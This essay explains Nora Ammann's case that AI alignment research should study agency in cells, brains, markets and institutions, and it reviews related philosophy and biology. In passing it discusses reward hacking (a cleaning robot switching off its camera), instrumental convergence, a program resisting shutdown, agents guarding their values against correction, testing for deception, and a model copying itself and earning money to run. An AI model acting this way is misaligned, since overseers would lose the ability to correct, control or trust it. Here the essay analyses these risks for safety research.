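# Nora Ammann's argument that AI alignment should learn from agency in living systems

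## What Ammann claims and how the argument runs

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Most of it concerns current machine-learning systems. Nora Ammann argues that the field should also study systems that behaved intelligently long before computers did, such as cells, brains, ecosystems, markets and institutions. Ammann's background is in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann* page.

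To act on that view, she co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021 with a collaborator who signs as TJ. The *PIBBSS* page on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment research first appears, has a one-line mission statement that Ammann last edited in August 2022. It says the aim is to help knowledge flow into alignment from the fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature. The best-known programme is a three-month summer fellowship that pairs, for example, a neuroscientist with an alignment mentor. In *New Executive Team and Board* (2024), Ammann announced that she was stepping down as director to join the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, and would sit on the PIBBSS board. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence.

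Three terms recur in Ammann's writing. An agent is a system that behaves as if it wants the world to be a certain way and acts with some competence to make it so. Goal-directedness is the tendency to reach the same end even when circumstances change. For example, a commuter takes a side street when the main road closes. A substrate is the material a process runs in, such as cells or computer chips.

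Ammann made her argument in *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, a series whose main posts on it date from August and October 2022. She discussed it again after a grant round in autumn 2023, when Nathan Labenz interviewed her for The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*.

### Studying systems that do not exist yet

Ammann told Labenz that she worries about AI because systems keep getting more capable, people hand them more and more consequential decisions, and nobody knows how to make them reliably do what we want.

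Anyone looking for a remedy faces what Ammann calls the problem of epistemic access, which is that researchers cannot observe and test the thing they want to understand. Scientists normally test a hypothesis against the phenomenon itself, and engineers try something, watch it fail and try something slightly different. Neither method works on the AI systems that worry Ammann most, because those systems do not exist yet. If such a system did exist, she adds, trial and error on it might do serious harm.

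These two obstacles change differently over time. Some of what counted as future AI in 2022 is now in daily use, and researchers can test it directly, so the first obstacle now applies to whatever AI comes next. The second gets worse as systems grow more powerful. When a new model comes out, the argument therefore loses some of its force for that model but still holds.

When PIBBSS announced its first fellowship in December 2021, it compared studying AI to studying alien life. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum has no aliens to observe, so in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* he reasons from evolution on Earth. He concludes that evolution constrains what organisms do far more than what they look like, so it is easier to answer how aliens would behave than what they would look like. PIBBSS hoped to do something similar with AI.

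Ammann pictures all possible forms of intelligent behaviour as a space, most of it unexplored, and classifies alignment research by how it tries to learn about the parts nobody can observe directly. She calls experimental work on current machine-learning systems "tinkering". This work starts from the kinds of system people already know how to build and extends outward from them. Researchers look for ways in which present systems are unsafe, try to fix them, and hope the lessons will generalise. The strategy therefore has to assume that future AI will resemble present AI in the respects that matter, since the lessons will generalise only if it does.

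Idealisation begins with models of perfectly rational agents from decision theory, formal epistemology and economics. It produced some of the classic arguments about AI risk, including instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. It assumes that highly advanced AI will act much like these ideal agents. Ammann gives two separate grounds for this approach. Very powerful systems may in practice come close to ideal reasoning, or the ideal may be a good simplified model to start from and make more realistic later, as scientists do in many fields. The drawback is that idealised models are hard to check against anything real.

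The third strategy, which PIBBSS exists to promote, is learning from intelligence-in-the-wild, which means studying intelligent behaviour in existing natural and social systems to learn about AI. It assumes that intelligent behaviour follows the same or similar principles, at least to some extent, across substrates and scales.

All three approaches rely on resemblance. A tinkerer infers from one model to its successor, a decision theorist from a mathematical ideal to a machine, and Ammann from living systems to AI. They differ in how close the resemblance is. A language model probably shares a substrate, much of its training method and a good part of its design with its successor, but it shares none of these with an ant colony. The more distant comparison has an advantage if the next generation of AI departs from present designs. Lessons tied to those designs may then no longer apply, while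 a principle that holds for both ant colonies and brains is less likely to depend on a particular design.

Ammann does not treat the divisions as strict, and she applies the third strategy to current systems as well as future ones. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand densely connected networks, and she told Labenz that researchers who look inside today's models could learn from which neuroscience methods worked.

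### The two premises

Ammann's strategy depends on two premises. The first is that people can observe intelligent behaviour in existing systems and understand it better by doing so. The second is that this behaviour follows principles which hold at least partly across substrates and scales, and which science can uncover. She describes the two premises as a kind of realism that treats intelligent behaviour as a natural phenomenon to investigate, and not just as a convenient way of talking.

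The first premise relies on a broad notion of intelligence. When Labenz asked for a definition, Ammann declined to give one and pointed to systems that do what she called systematic work. An economy allocates resources, to some extent efficiently, and she said she would be "pretty bad" at that job. An embryo starts as a single cell and has to sort out which parts go where and which proteins to make. She sees no sharp boundary between such cases and the ones people ordinarily call intelligent.

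A wider notion of agency gives researchers more to observe, but makes it less obvious that everything it covers works by common principles, as the second premise holds. That premise needs almost no defense if only human beings count as agents, but researchers then learn little from it. It becomes much harder to defend once embryos and economies are included.

Ammann's defence is that the principles need only be mostly independent of substrate to yield useful lessons. She draws on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who distinguishes paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. A theory can describe the paradigm precisely even though real populations fit it to varying degrees. She wants to treat intelligence the same way and study the departures from the paradigm too. She says the research is trying to answer the question of how far the same principles apply.

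That is candid, but it also makes the second premise hard to refute, since any mismatch between two systems can be called a marginal case. The strategy would fail if it produced nothing useful, but a single counterexample would not defeat it.

Her main example of such research is the work of biologist Michael Levin's laboratory, which treats the growth of a body as problem-solving by a collective of cells. Other biologists object to such language. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne call it theoretically unsound to claim that organisms have an agency that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Ammann's argument does not depend on that view. She told Labenz she wanted a "naturalized account", one that explains how the behaviour comes about.

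### When an analogy is usable

Any two things can be compared, so the strategy needs a way to tell good comparisons from bad ones. Ammann takes hers from *The Sciences of the Artificial*, by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Simon distinguishes an artefact's inner system from the outer environment in which it has to succeed. Many different inner systems can do the same job in the same environment, which he calls functional equivalence. If the inner system is well adapted, its behaviour depends largely on the environment, so an observer can predict much of that behaviour without knowing how the inner system works.

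Simon adds that people usually want to predict only a few of a system's properties. When those properties arise from how the parts fit together, people can ignore most facts about the parts. Ammann concludes from this that an analogy between two systems is usable to the extent that they are functionally equivalent, and to the extent that one can set aside the details of their construction without losing what matters to the behaviour in question.

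Simon's example is electricity. The power that reached his house from an early atomic generating station at Shippingport did not "simulate" power from a coal plant or a windmill. Maxwell's equations hold for all three. Ammann's central claim is that intelligent behaviour is a robust abstraction of the same sort.

Simon could ignore the power station because physicists already had Maxwell's equations and could use them to tell which details were irrelevant. Nobody has an equivalent for intelligence. To apply the second condition to a brain and a language model, a researcher has to judge which details can safely be ignored, and that is close to what the comparison was supposed to reveal. In practice, the test works better as a list of things to check than as a filter to apply beforehand.

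Analogies that pass, or might pass, have several uses in her account. They can prompt questions nobody had thought to ask. They can also exploit what she calls a knowledge gradient, where one system is much better understood than another. For example, biologists know a lot about biological evolution, and if cultural evolution resembles it, that knowledge suggests where to look when studying culture. Analogies can also suggest designs and ways that designs fail.

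Her question about markets is an example of that last use. It concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A machine-learning system trained towards a high score can learn to score well without doing what the score stood for. Firms similarly pursue profit, which loosely stands in for the value they provide to customers. Ammann asks why, if the analogy holds, markets have not drifted into producing only profit.

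Ammann's evidence that markets still serve human welfare is that people still get things they value from them, though she allows that this fails in places, perhaps in marketing. To find what keeps markets tied to human welfare, she looks at a case where that tie is missing, along lines the blogger Scott Alexander explored. An AI-run firm makes machines for mining iron and sells them to a second AI-run firm. The second firm mines iron and sells it to the first, which builds more machines. Both firms' profits rise, but no human benefits. Ammann calls this a value grounding problem. Real markets keep some grounding because the feedback loops that raise profit still depend partly on human welfare.

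A designer can then ask what would keep a trained system grounded in a comparable way. Ammann also wonders whether policies against monopoly and rent-seeking hold lessons for making such systems more robust. She leaves both questions open. The analogy starts to weaken when taken further. Customers can repeatedly refuse to buy, with their own money at stake, whereas people who rate a model's answers during training see only a sample and lose nothing if they rate one wrongly. If repeated refusal is what protects markets, training as usually practised lacks that protection. This detailed comparison gives a more specific warning than "beware of bad metrics".

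Ammann tried a similar argument about language in an early forum note. People coordinate very successfully through words even though no proof ties words to meanings, so a system of symbols can work while being only reliable enough. She suggested that alignment might work this way too, but also raised the objection that a very powerful optimiser may need more certainty than ordinary conversation does.

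### A bet or a prerequisite

Ammann's writing supports the claim that alignment researchers should also learn from living systems, which is easily confused with the stronger claim, which her writing does not support, that alignment cannot succeed until they have.

In October 2022 Ammann called the strategy an epistemic bet. She wrote that nobody can be sure an approach will produce results before trying it, and that thinking in terms of bets makes it natural to back several approaches, as an investor spreads money across a portfolio. Her 2021 list of ten fields that might help, from evolutionary biology to institutional economics, is even more tentative. She warned that it favoured subjects she happened to have come across, and that in some cases she was only suggesting there might be something interesting.

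The later PIBBSS documents mostly keep this tone. The partial exception is *Retrospective* (2024), a review of the 2023 fellowship, in which Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić wrote that many areas of expertise outside computer science have "useful (if not critical)" insight to contribute. This is probably the organisation's strongest wording, though the brackets soften it. They also wrote of expanding a "portfolio of AI safety bets". Two months later, *PIBBSS is hiring in a variety of roles* again referred to "research bets", which were by then fewer and more specific.

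Ammann comes closest to stating a prerequisite in the interview, when she discusses evaluations, which test whether an AI system shows some dangerous behaviour. She said that testing for deception requires a good account of what deception is, and that such an account is hard to give. For example, a model that states a falsehood may be mistaken or may be trying to plant a false belief, and a test that only counts falsehoods can't distinguish the two. She made the same point about researchers who search a model's internals for planning, because they need to know what planning would look like there.

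Clear concepts are a real requirement, but they would make biology a requirement only if they could come from nowhere else, and Ammann does not say that. Philosophers might supply them, or experimenters might arrive at them by refining their own tests. In *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses, and some guesses for how to deal with them* (2023), Ammann and a co-author recommend that researchers state working definitions of their fuzzy terms, use them, and improve them over time, which would let testing start before the concepts are fully clear.

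In the interview, Ammann called it "quite crucial" not to begin from concepts modelled on human beings. Evolution fitted human minds to notice events at certain sizes and speeds, and an AI system might do something important well outside that range. Studying a variety of non-human systems is one way to look beyond such concepts, though here too she did not claim it was the only way.

### The charge of shallowness

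Before its first fellows started, PIBBSS published a list of ways it could fail. The first worry on the list was that the new analogies would be shallow, making them useless at best and confusing at worst. PIBBSS illustrated how badly this can go by citing an attack on biology-based AI forecasts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Such forecasts take a quantity from biology, such as the computation a brain performs, and estimate when computers will match it. Yudkowsky objected that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is a poor guide to the other.

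An analogy based on how much computation a system uses fails Simon's test, because computation is an inner detail and a usable analogy must be able to leave such details out. Yudkowsky's criticism therefore does not rule out comparisons of function. But Ammann does not always limit herself to those. She mentioned the size of mammalian brains to Labenz as one of the facts that might inform AI forecasts.

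PIBBSS's first reply was to bring in people who know the other field. Ammann calls their work epistemic translation, which means reworking knowledge from one field so that another can use it and check it. This takes detailed knowledge of both fields, a sense of which ideas might carry over, and the patience to find where the comparison fails. Alignment researchers had expected to do all of this alone, and hardly any had the time. PIBBSS named Steven Byrnes, who more or less taught himself neuroscience, as the exception. When a biologist and an alignment researcher work together, each can notice when their own field is being oversimplified.

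Two other worries on the list got weaker answers. The first was that deep and shallow analogies are hard to tell apart at a glance, so someone can waste a summer on a bad one. PIBBSS let alignment researchers propose the projects, expecting them to mentor only what they found promising, and accepted that most attempts might fail as long as a few succeeded. But a mentor's enthusiasm is weak evidence that an analogy is deep. The second worry was that work across disciplines may be too prone to misunderstanding, and the answer was essentially to try it and see.

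Ammann's second reply is that we can also learn from an analogy that fails, perhaps more than from one that holds. Her example is ecology, where models describe species that compete for space and resources. She told Labenz that fellows had found it hard to choose good equivalents for space and resources when several language models exchange text, and that no experiment of this type had yet shifted her views much. The difficulty does at least identify something that a theory of interacting AI systems would have to specify.

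Labenz also had doubts. He tries to avoid analogies when he studies current models because he finds that they confuse more often than they help. He observed that a body has cells, tissues and a whole organism that steer one another, and he could see little like that in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. He wondered how to tell how much to believe.

Ammann answered that no single analogy is true and that one should always be suspicious of analogies. She recommends collecting several independent ones and trusting the features they share. She also distinguishes loose comparisons, which are good for generating hypotheses, from mathematical models, which can help reject them. She made a similar point in her 2022 posts, where she wrote that an attractive analogy is only the start of an investigation and that intuition sooner or later needs grounding in experiment or formal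 work.

This reply depends on the analogies being independent. Suppose each of three analogies has a one in three chance of suggesting a feature that AI does not have. If their errors are unrelated, all three will mislead in the same way about one time in 27. If they share a source of error, the figure can stay as high as one in three. Natural systems do share a source, because evolution produced brains, ant colonies and ecosystems, as well as the creatures that make up markets. These systems may therefore agree on a point because of their common history and not because intelligence has to work that way. Current machine-learning systems and mathematical models of ideal agents lack that history, so they make a better cross-check. This is a reason to want tinkering and idealisation alongside the study of living things.

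## Conceptual work on what makes something an agent

Ammann wants researchers to study goals in cells, animals and institutions, which assumes that those systems have goals in some real sense. Her essay *On the nature of purpose* (2021) discusses an exchange of letters in which the philosophers Alex Rosenberg and Daniel Dennett argue over whether purposes exist in nature.

Rosenberg and Dennett share most of their outlook. Both think science can in principle explain everything that happens by its causes, and both credit Darwin with explaining the living world. Rosenberg concludes that Darwin explained purpose away. On this view, once a biologist has explained hibernation by variation, inheritance and survival, saying that bears hibernate to get through the winter adds nothing. He accepts that people experience intentions and meaning, and that talk of purposes used to be helpful, but he thinks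 science now has better tools. As Ammann reads him, anyone who wants to keep purposes in science must identify a mechanism by which natural selection turns reasons into causes.

Dennett calls purposes a "user-illusion", a simplified but useful way of registering what matters in the world. Ammann explains this by treating intentions as patterns. Someone who assumes that a dog wants its dinner can predict much of what the dog will do while ignoring nearly everything about its nerves and muscles. The pattern exists in the dog's behaviour, although it is useful only to observers.

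As for the mechanism, Dennett replies that natural selection never had to represent reasons. Bears have a good reason to hibernate and trees have a good reason to grow tall, but neither represents its reason anywhere. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. Humans, who have language, do represent reasons, and a representation is a physical thing that can have effects. For example, a patient may go for a walk because a doctor explained why they should walk more.

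This works only if representations have fairly definite meanings. Dennett argues that they do, based on what he calls the cryptographer's constraint, which is that in practice nobody can design even a modestly complex code with two reasonable decodings. It is hard to compose a crossword with two complete solutions, and it would be far harder to write two equally good translation programs that covered every human language and disagreed with each other.

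Ammann agrees with Dennett except on his claim that only humans represent reasons. She thinks this ability comes in degrees and that some other animals have a little of it.

Dennett's answer to Rosenberg is therefore strongest for people and weakest for the cells and embryos that Ammann also wants to learn from. A cell has free-floating rationales, and an observer may predict it better by attributing a goal to it, but Rosenberg could accept both points and still say that the goal doesn't cause the cell's behavior. The essay justifies talking about a cell's goals where this improves prediction, but leaves open whether anything inside the cell corresponds to them.

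### What expected utility theory leaves out

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of a rational agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four consistency conditions behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. One condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

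Suppose a walker takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. An economist can infer that getting wet is five times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella, since the risk of getting wet and the burden of carrying the umbrella balance at 20% (0.2 × 5 = 1). If the economist then says she took the umbrella today because she dislikes getting wet, that explanation only restates the choices it was inferred from.

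In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* (2023), a written dialogue with Mateusz Bagiński, Ammann argues that expected utility theory gives a static picture of an agent and does not explain how real agents come to have values or how those values work. She accepts that the theory was never meant to explain this. She instead criticizes people who infer preferences from choices and then treat the preferences as objects that explain the choices.

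In the theory's defence, Bagiński suggested that it might be an ideal that real agents can aim for without reaching, or a useful simplification to start from, as Ammann had already granted idealised models can be. He also suggested that its flaw might be that it pictures a finished agent placed in the world, when real agents grow out of the world gradually. Ammann thinks the theory is inadequate for adults as well as for agents that are still growing up, because agents keep meeting things they have no attitude towards. For example, people who valued privacy before face-recognition cameras existed had to work out what privacy meant once the cameras arrived, and their values changed along with their beliefs. She suspects that this happens often, but says it is an empirical question that is hard to settle.

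The disagreement matters for AI because expected utility theory implies that a rational agent will usually protect its current preferences, since changing them would make it do less to satisfy them. If that holds for advanced AI, correcting a system's values could be very difficult. Ammann allows that a powerful enough system might come close to this ideal of rationality and be able to keep its own values from changing. But her best guess is that even highly advanced systems will stay so entangled with their surroundings that their values keep shifting. She gives reasons for this guess but no evidence from AI systems.

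### Three constraints on possible agents

In January 2024 Bagiński and Ammann published a forum post, written mostly by Bagiński, to address some of what expected utility theory lacks. They picture a space of all possible agents, where humans and other animals crowd some regions and other regions are empty. They ask what makes some kinds of agent impossible or unlikely, and propose three sources of constraint.

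They call the first "thinghood". Before an agent can pursue anything, it has to persist as something distinct from its surroundings. Here they draw on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It separates a thing from its environment by a Markov blanket, a set of in-between states through which all influence has to pass. A cell's membrane is the easiest example. Anyone who knew the complete state of the membrane would learn nothing more about the inside of the cell from the state of the fluid around it. In symbols, if *i* stands for the internal states, *e* for the external states and *b* for the blanket, then

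P(*i*, *e* | *b*) = P(*i* | *b*) × P(*e* | *b*).

In this framework, free energy is roughly a measure of how poorly the internal states predict what arrives through the blanket. The principle holds that anything that persists will behave as if it were keeping its free energy low. Bagiński and Ammann see a conflict here that every agent has to manage, because complete isolation would protect it but also cut it off from the food and information it needs.

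Ammann thinks this is of limited use to researchers by itself. She said in the dialogue that the mathematics, even if correct, "doesn't constrain the world very much", and compared it to evolutionary theory, which is true but doesn't predict what a particular mouse's offspring will look like.

The second constraint is natural selection. Ammann had already borrowed Godfrey-Smith's distinction between paradigm and marginal cases of evolution, and the post sets out the framework behind it. Godfrey-Smith places populations along five dimensions:

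- how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits
- how far success depends on an individual's own traits and not on luck, such as being struck by lightning
- whether small changes in traits usually make small differences to success
- how much variation there is
- how far one individual's reproduction comes at another's expense

Paradigm cases fall between two extremes. If copying is too faithful, evolution stalls, and if it is too inaccurate, each generation loses what the last one gained. Cancer and cultural change are marginal cases because they have only some of the features of paradigm cases.

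The third constraint is reason. Once an agent can compare possible actions and predict their consequences, logic and probability apply to it whatever its history. Bagiński and Ammann cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who showed that ordinary probability is the only measure of plausibility that satisfies three modest requirements, including consistency and rough agreement with common sense. An evolved creature and a machine that both meet those requirements must therefore handle uncertainty the same way.

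### What success would look like

Bagiński and Ammann take their model of success from biology. In the early 1930s Max Kleiber found that an animal's resting energy use is proportional to its weight raised to the power ¾. A 200-kilogram lion weighs about 10,000 times as much as a 20-gram mouse, so it should use about 10,000^(3/4) = 1,000 times as much energy, or a tenth as much per gram. Kleiber had expected a power of ⅔, which would have given about 464 times as much energy.

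Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist later derived the ¾ exponent from three assumptions about the networks that carry nutrients through a body, although other biologists dispute the derivation.

Similar work on bacteria led to predictions about which organisms can exist. As a bacterium gets bigger, ribosomes (the structures that make its proteins) take up a growing share of its volume. At about 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres, the volume of a cube a hundredth of a millimetre across, they would fill the whole cell. A bacterium of about 10⁻²¹ cubic metres would have room only for its DNA. Real bacteria mostly stay between these limits, and those outside them have unusual designs. The giant *Thiomargarita* can exceed the upper limit because storage compartments take up about 98% of its volume and need few proteins. The smallest bacteria have reduced genomes and thinner membranes.

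This model is attractive because it explains both the typical cases and what something must do to be an exception. But Kleiber could weigh his animals and measure their energy use, and nobody has comparable measurements for agency. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Henry Potter, who has worked on agency with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, said that developing such measures would be the main way to make it a scientific concept. Bagiński and Ammann propose categories of constraint and leave the formal theory to later work.

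Kleiber's law also has limits that bear on Ammann's premise that principles carry over between substrates. The ¾ power holds within many groups of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have nuclei, but across all the groups pooled together, energy use rises almost in proportion to weight. In bacteria and other cells without nuclei, it rises roughly with the square of weight, so a tenfold increase in weight means about a hundredfold increase in energy use. The law changes between bacteria and mammals even though they share a common ancestor and much the same basic chemistry. A law of agency that applied to both mammals and machines would have to hold across a much larger difference.

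### What carries over to designed agents

In the post, the three constraints take effect in order, because stable things have to exist before selection can act on them, and selection has to produce fairly sophisticated minds before reason can affect them. Bagiński and Ammann concede that this order holds only for agents that arise from matter with no agents in it. A designer who builds an agent from scratch doesn't have to follow it.

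People design AI systems, so we can learn little about them from the order of the constraints. The separate constraints may still apply, but some apply better than others. Reason applies best, since probability is the same for any system that uses it. Reason is also the constraint that decision theorists and logicians already study without drawing on biology.

Selection applies less well to AI systems. Bagiński suggested in the dialogue that systems developed along current lines would be marginal Darwinian cases at best, and Godfrey-Smith's dimensions help explain why. Copies of a model are normally identical, which puts them at the end of the inheritance scale where evolution stalls, and most differences between one model and the next come from engineers' decisions. Under Godfrey-Smith's framework, AI systems would move closer to the paradigm case if they copied themselves with small alterations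 and the altered versions competed for computing power.

Thinghood raises a different difficulty. When a company runs thousands of copies of one model, the thing that persists might be the stored model, a single conversation or the whole group of copies. Few animals pose this problem, but ant colonies do, and Ammann's approach can draw on biologists' long experience of deciding when to treat a colony as one individual. However, the study of living systems is most informative about the two constraints that apply least cleanly to AI, so her general argument is weaker for AI than for newly arising life.

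### The objection from self-maintenance

Some theorists of biology think the comparison fails for a deeper reason. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms are agents because they make themselves. In a cell, metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only under the right chemical conditions, and a membrane made of these proteins and fats maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. Each part of this loop depends on the others, and an organism's first goal is to keep the loop going. Nobody assigned it that goal, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from the people who wrote it, trained it or chose its data.

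Jaeger adds that computer engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because the enzymes that read its genome are made by reading it. He grants that a program could imitate self-production, and that researchers have known this for decades, but he denies that the imitation would be an agent. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to what a system notices. It argues that some things matter to a creature because it can die and so has a stake in its surroundings, while nothing is relevant to an algorithm because it has no stake.

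In 2023 Jaeger also forecast that the current approach to AI was extremely unlikely to produce general intelligence, and that algorithms would not be able to handle common sense or ambiguity. AI progress since then has counted against this forecast about abilities, but Jaeger's claim about where goals come from does not depend on it.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from the free energy principle, the same framework that Ammann uses for thinghood. He argues that living things use random fluctuations in their own matter, which help drive what they do. Digital computers have to suppress such fluctuations to keep ones and zeros distinct. Kiefer argues that a simulated agent therefore has no motivation of its own, and that people cannot share values with a system that values nothing. "Deep" alignment would need hardware in which the physics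 and the thinking are the same process. Even deep alignment would not be enough in practice, since he accepts that on his account plankton are deeply aligned with humans.

Kiefer says his view predicts reward hacking, which is a case of Goodhart's law in a trained system. One example is a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it never registers a mess. But a simpler explanation, that the designers rewarded the wrong thing, covers the same cases without any claim about hardware. Animals and people also pursue rewards in self-defeating ways, as Kiefer notes in discussing addiction. A better test would train the same system on digital hardware and on the kind he recommends, and compare how often reward hacking occurs on each.

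Ammann defines an agent by how it behaves, so her project remains viable even if Jaeger and Kiefer are right about what a true agent is. A system that acts as if it wants more computing power can take it whether or not it wants anything in Jaeger's sense. But the objection could undermine any comparison in which the behaviour depends on bodily need. Jaeger would say that such comparisons fail Simon's test, because an organism's goals come from its inner workings, which therefore can't be set aside.

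Self-preservation shows how a comparison that fails in this way can still be useful. An organism has to work constantly to stay in existence, whereas a stored program persists without doing anything. The program might still resist being switched off, but because of instrumental convergence: it can't finish its task once it is off. An animal avoids death even when it has nothing left to do, while a program whose only goal is its task should not resist shutdown once the task is done. Researchers who copied the animal case directly would miss this difference, which the objection from self-maintenance helps them see.

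Self-maintenance is also harder to apply as a dividing line than Jaeger's contrast suggests. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a thought experiment to decide which biological systems are candidates for having goals. They ask whether a system could maintain itself and reproduce if it were removed and put back at a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms pass, as do many cells and whole honey bee colonies. Genes fail, and so do most tissues and organs, which die unless a surgeon reconnects them. Some stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome pass only if other stretches supply the enzymes they need.

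The last case shows that the answer depends on what the environment provides. Bourrat and Barron restrict their test to biology, but it suggests how an AI system's status might change. A model that stops when its operators stop paying for electricity resembles an organ. One that could copy itself to new machines and earn the money to run there would look more like a free-living cell. The test also excludes tissues, whereas Levin treats groups of cells as agents in his experiments. Bourrat and Barron allow that describing a system by its goals can be a useful shortcut even when the system fails their test, but warn that it can hide important details.

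### Whether agency is one thing

Bagiński and Ammann hope for a general theory of agents, and agency may be too varied to have one. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts that go by the name. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of his 2023 paper for alignment researchers, sets them out:

| Concept | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The behaviour has an internal cause | A rat moves its own paw, as opposed to a scientist moving it |
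| Intelligent | The system senses its surroundings and responds | A thermostat |
| Rational | Its choices are consistent, as if it maximised utility | Possibly a pigeon choosing between foods |
| Intentional | Its actions come from beliefs and desires | A person |

A result about one kind of agent may not hold for another. According to the summary, none of the four clearly captures the long-range pursuit of consequences, which is one of alignment researchers' biggest worries.

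Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, raises a more basic doubt, that the processes we call goal-directed may have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone trying to do something. Biologists and philosophers have applied the term to embryos, migrating salmon, body temperature control and engines, but explaining how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't explain how a salmon finds its home stream. Psychologists have also found that people readily see purpose where there is none.

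*Concepts of agency in biology* replies that confusion about a concept can clear up. Physicists resolved the confusion about temperature, for example. The same could happen with agency, but study sometimes shows that a single concept covers different things, as when jade turned out to be two minerals. That outcome would be less of a problem for Ammann's strategy than for the hoped-for general theory, because a researcher who compares an ant colony with a group of AI systems needs only one principle that holds for both. The researcher does have to specify which kind of agency the comparison concerns.

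DiFrisco and Gawne, whose criticism of *Biological agency* came up earlier, also object that it is circular to explain an organism's behaviour by its agency. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticise, told Quanta Magazine that they had misunderstood the proposal, and that the hypothesis that agency is widespread in living things can be tested. Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, agrees that anyone who says ordinary mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain agency needs strong proof, but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne criticise too broad a range of views. The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who treats agency as a complete explanation, but Ammann wants a naturalised account, which commits her to finding the mechanism behind it.

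Okasha's own suggestion makes that search harder, because he thinks many different goals could explain the same outward behaviour. Plankton move up and down in the water each day in response to light, but the benefit probably comes from something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. Someone watching them in a lake could not tell whether they were responding to light or to predators, but an experimenter could find out by changing the light with a lamp. The same problem arises when a trained AI system has learned to pursue something that merely accompanied what its designers wanted.

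Okasha argues that if goal-directed processes do form a real category, their most promising common feature is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. Ammann defines agents by behaviour, so her definition would include systems without such a state. *Portia* spiders, for example, make long detours to reach their prey. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they seem to plan the route in advance. Biologists likewise have to intervene in a growing tissue and see what changes to find out whether it represents the shape it is growing into or follows a similarly simple rule.

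## Experiments on cells and tissues

Ammann's main example of the research she wants is the work of Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University, which intervenes in growing tissue to find out what controls its shape. She values this work largely because it combines theory with experiments and engineering.

Levin takes his definition of intelligence from the psychologist William James, who described it as the ability to reach a fixed goal by different means. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) add that this ability comes in degrees. At a minimum, a system has to keep working towards its goal despite difficulties and be able to reach it from different starting points, which a thermostat can do and a lump of granite can't.

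Levin thinks a growing body meets James's definition too. He pictures the shapes a body could take as a space that its cells navigate together to reach one particular shape. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, give the example of kidney tubules in newts. A cross-section of a tubule normally contains 8 to 10 cells around a channel. Newts with extra copies of the genome have larger cells, and fewer of them build the same structure. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the channel. The cells reach the same result by a different method, as the definition requires.

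If cells return to a target, something in the tissue must store it, and Levin proposes that electricity does this. Cells of all kinds, not only nerve cells, keep a voltage across their outer membranes, usually with the inside negative. Channels called gap junctions join neighbouring cells and let electrical signals pass between them, so a tissue forms a network. In Levin's proposal, the pattern of voltages across this network carries the target shape, much as a brain's electrical activity carries information, and brains are a faster version of something cells were already doing.

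### Flatworms with two heads

Planarian flatworms are useful for testing this idea because a piece cut from one regrows whatever is missing. Tufts Now's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) describes an experiment in which Durant, Levin and colleagues cut out the middle sections of worms and briefly blocked the pieces' gap junctions with a chemical called octanol. About 25% of the pieces grew a head at both ends, and 72% became normal-looking worms.

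The change can outlast the drug. According to the 2016 review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, Oviedo and colleagues found that two-headed worms of the species *Dugesia japonica* kept regrowing two heads when cut again in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues.

The normal-looking worms from the 2017 experiment had also changed, and some produced two-headed worms when the researchers cut them again. Their tissue structure, stem cells and the activity of key genes for telling head from tail all looked normal. But their pattern of voltages was different, and The Scientist quotes the researchers as saying that this pattern is where "the altered regenerative bodyplan is stored".

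This is good evidence that something in the tissue stores information about what to regrow. A worm with one head can carry a plan for two, so its present anatomy can't be all that guides regrowth. But the plan may be much simpler than a picture of a worm. The 2016 review also describes experiments in which Beane and colleagues changed the voltages directly. Worms grew two heads when their cells were made less negative inside, and none when the cells were made more negative. These results would fit a local rule that a wound grows a head if the voltage there is above some threshold. Tissue that followed this rule would need only a setting at each end and no representation of the whole body, just as *Portia* spiders need no map of their route. Drugs that act on serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine signalling also produced both headless and two-headed worms, so voltage is only one of several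 ways to change the outcome.

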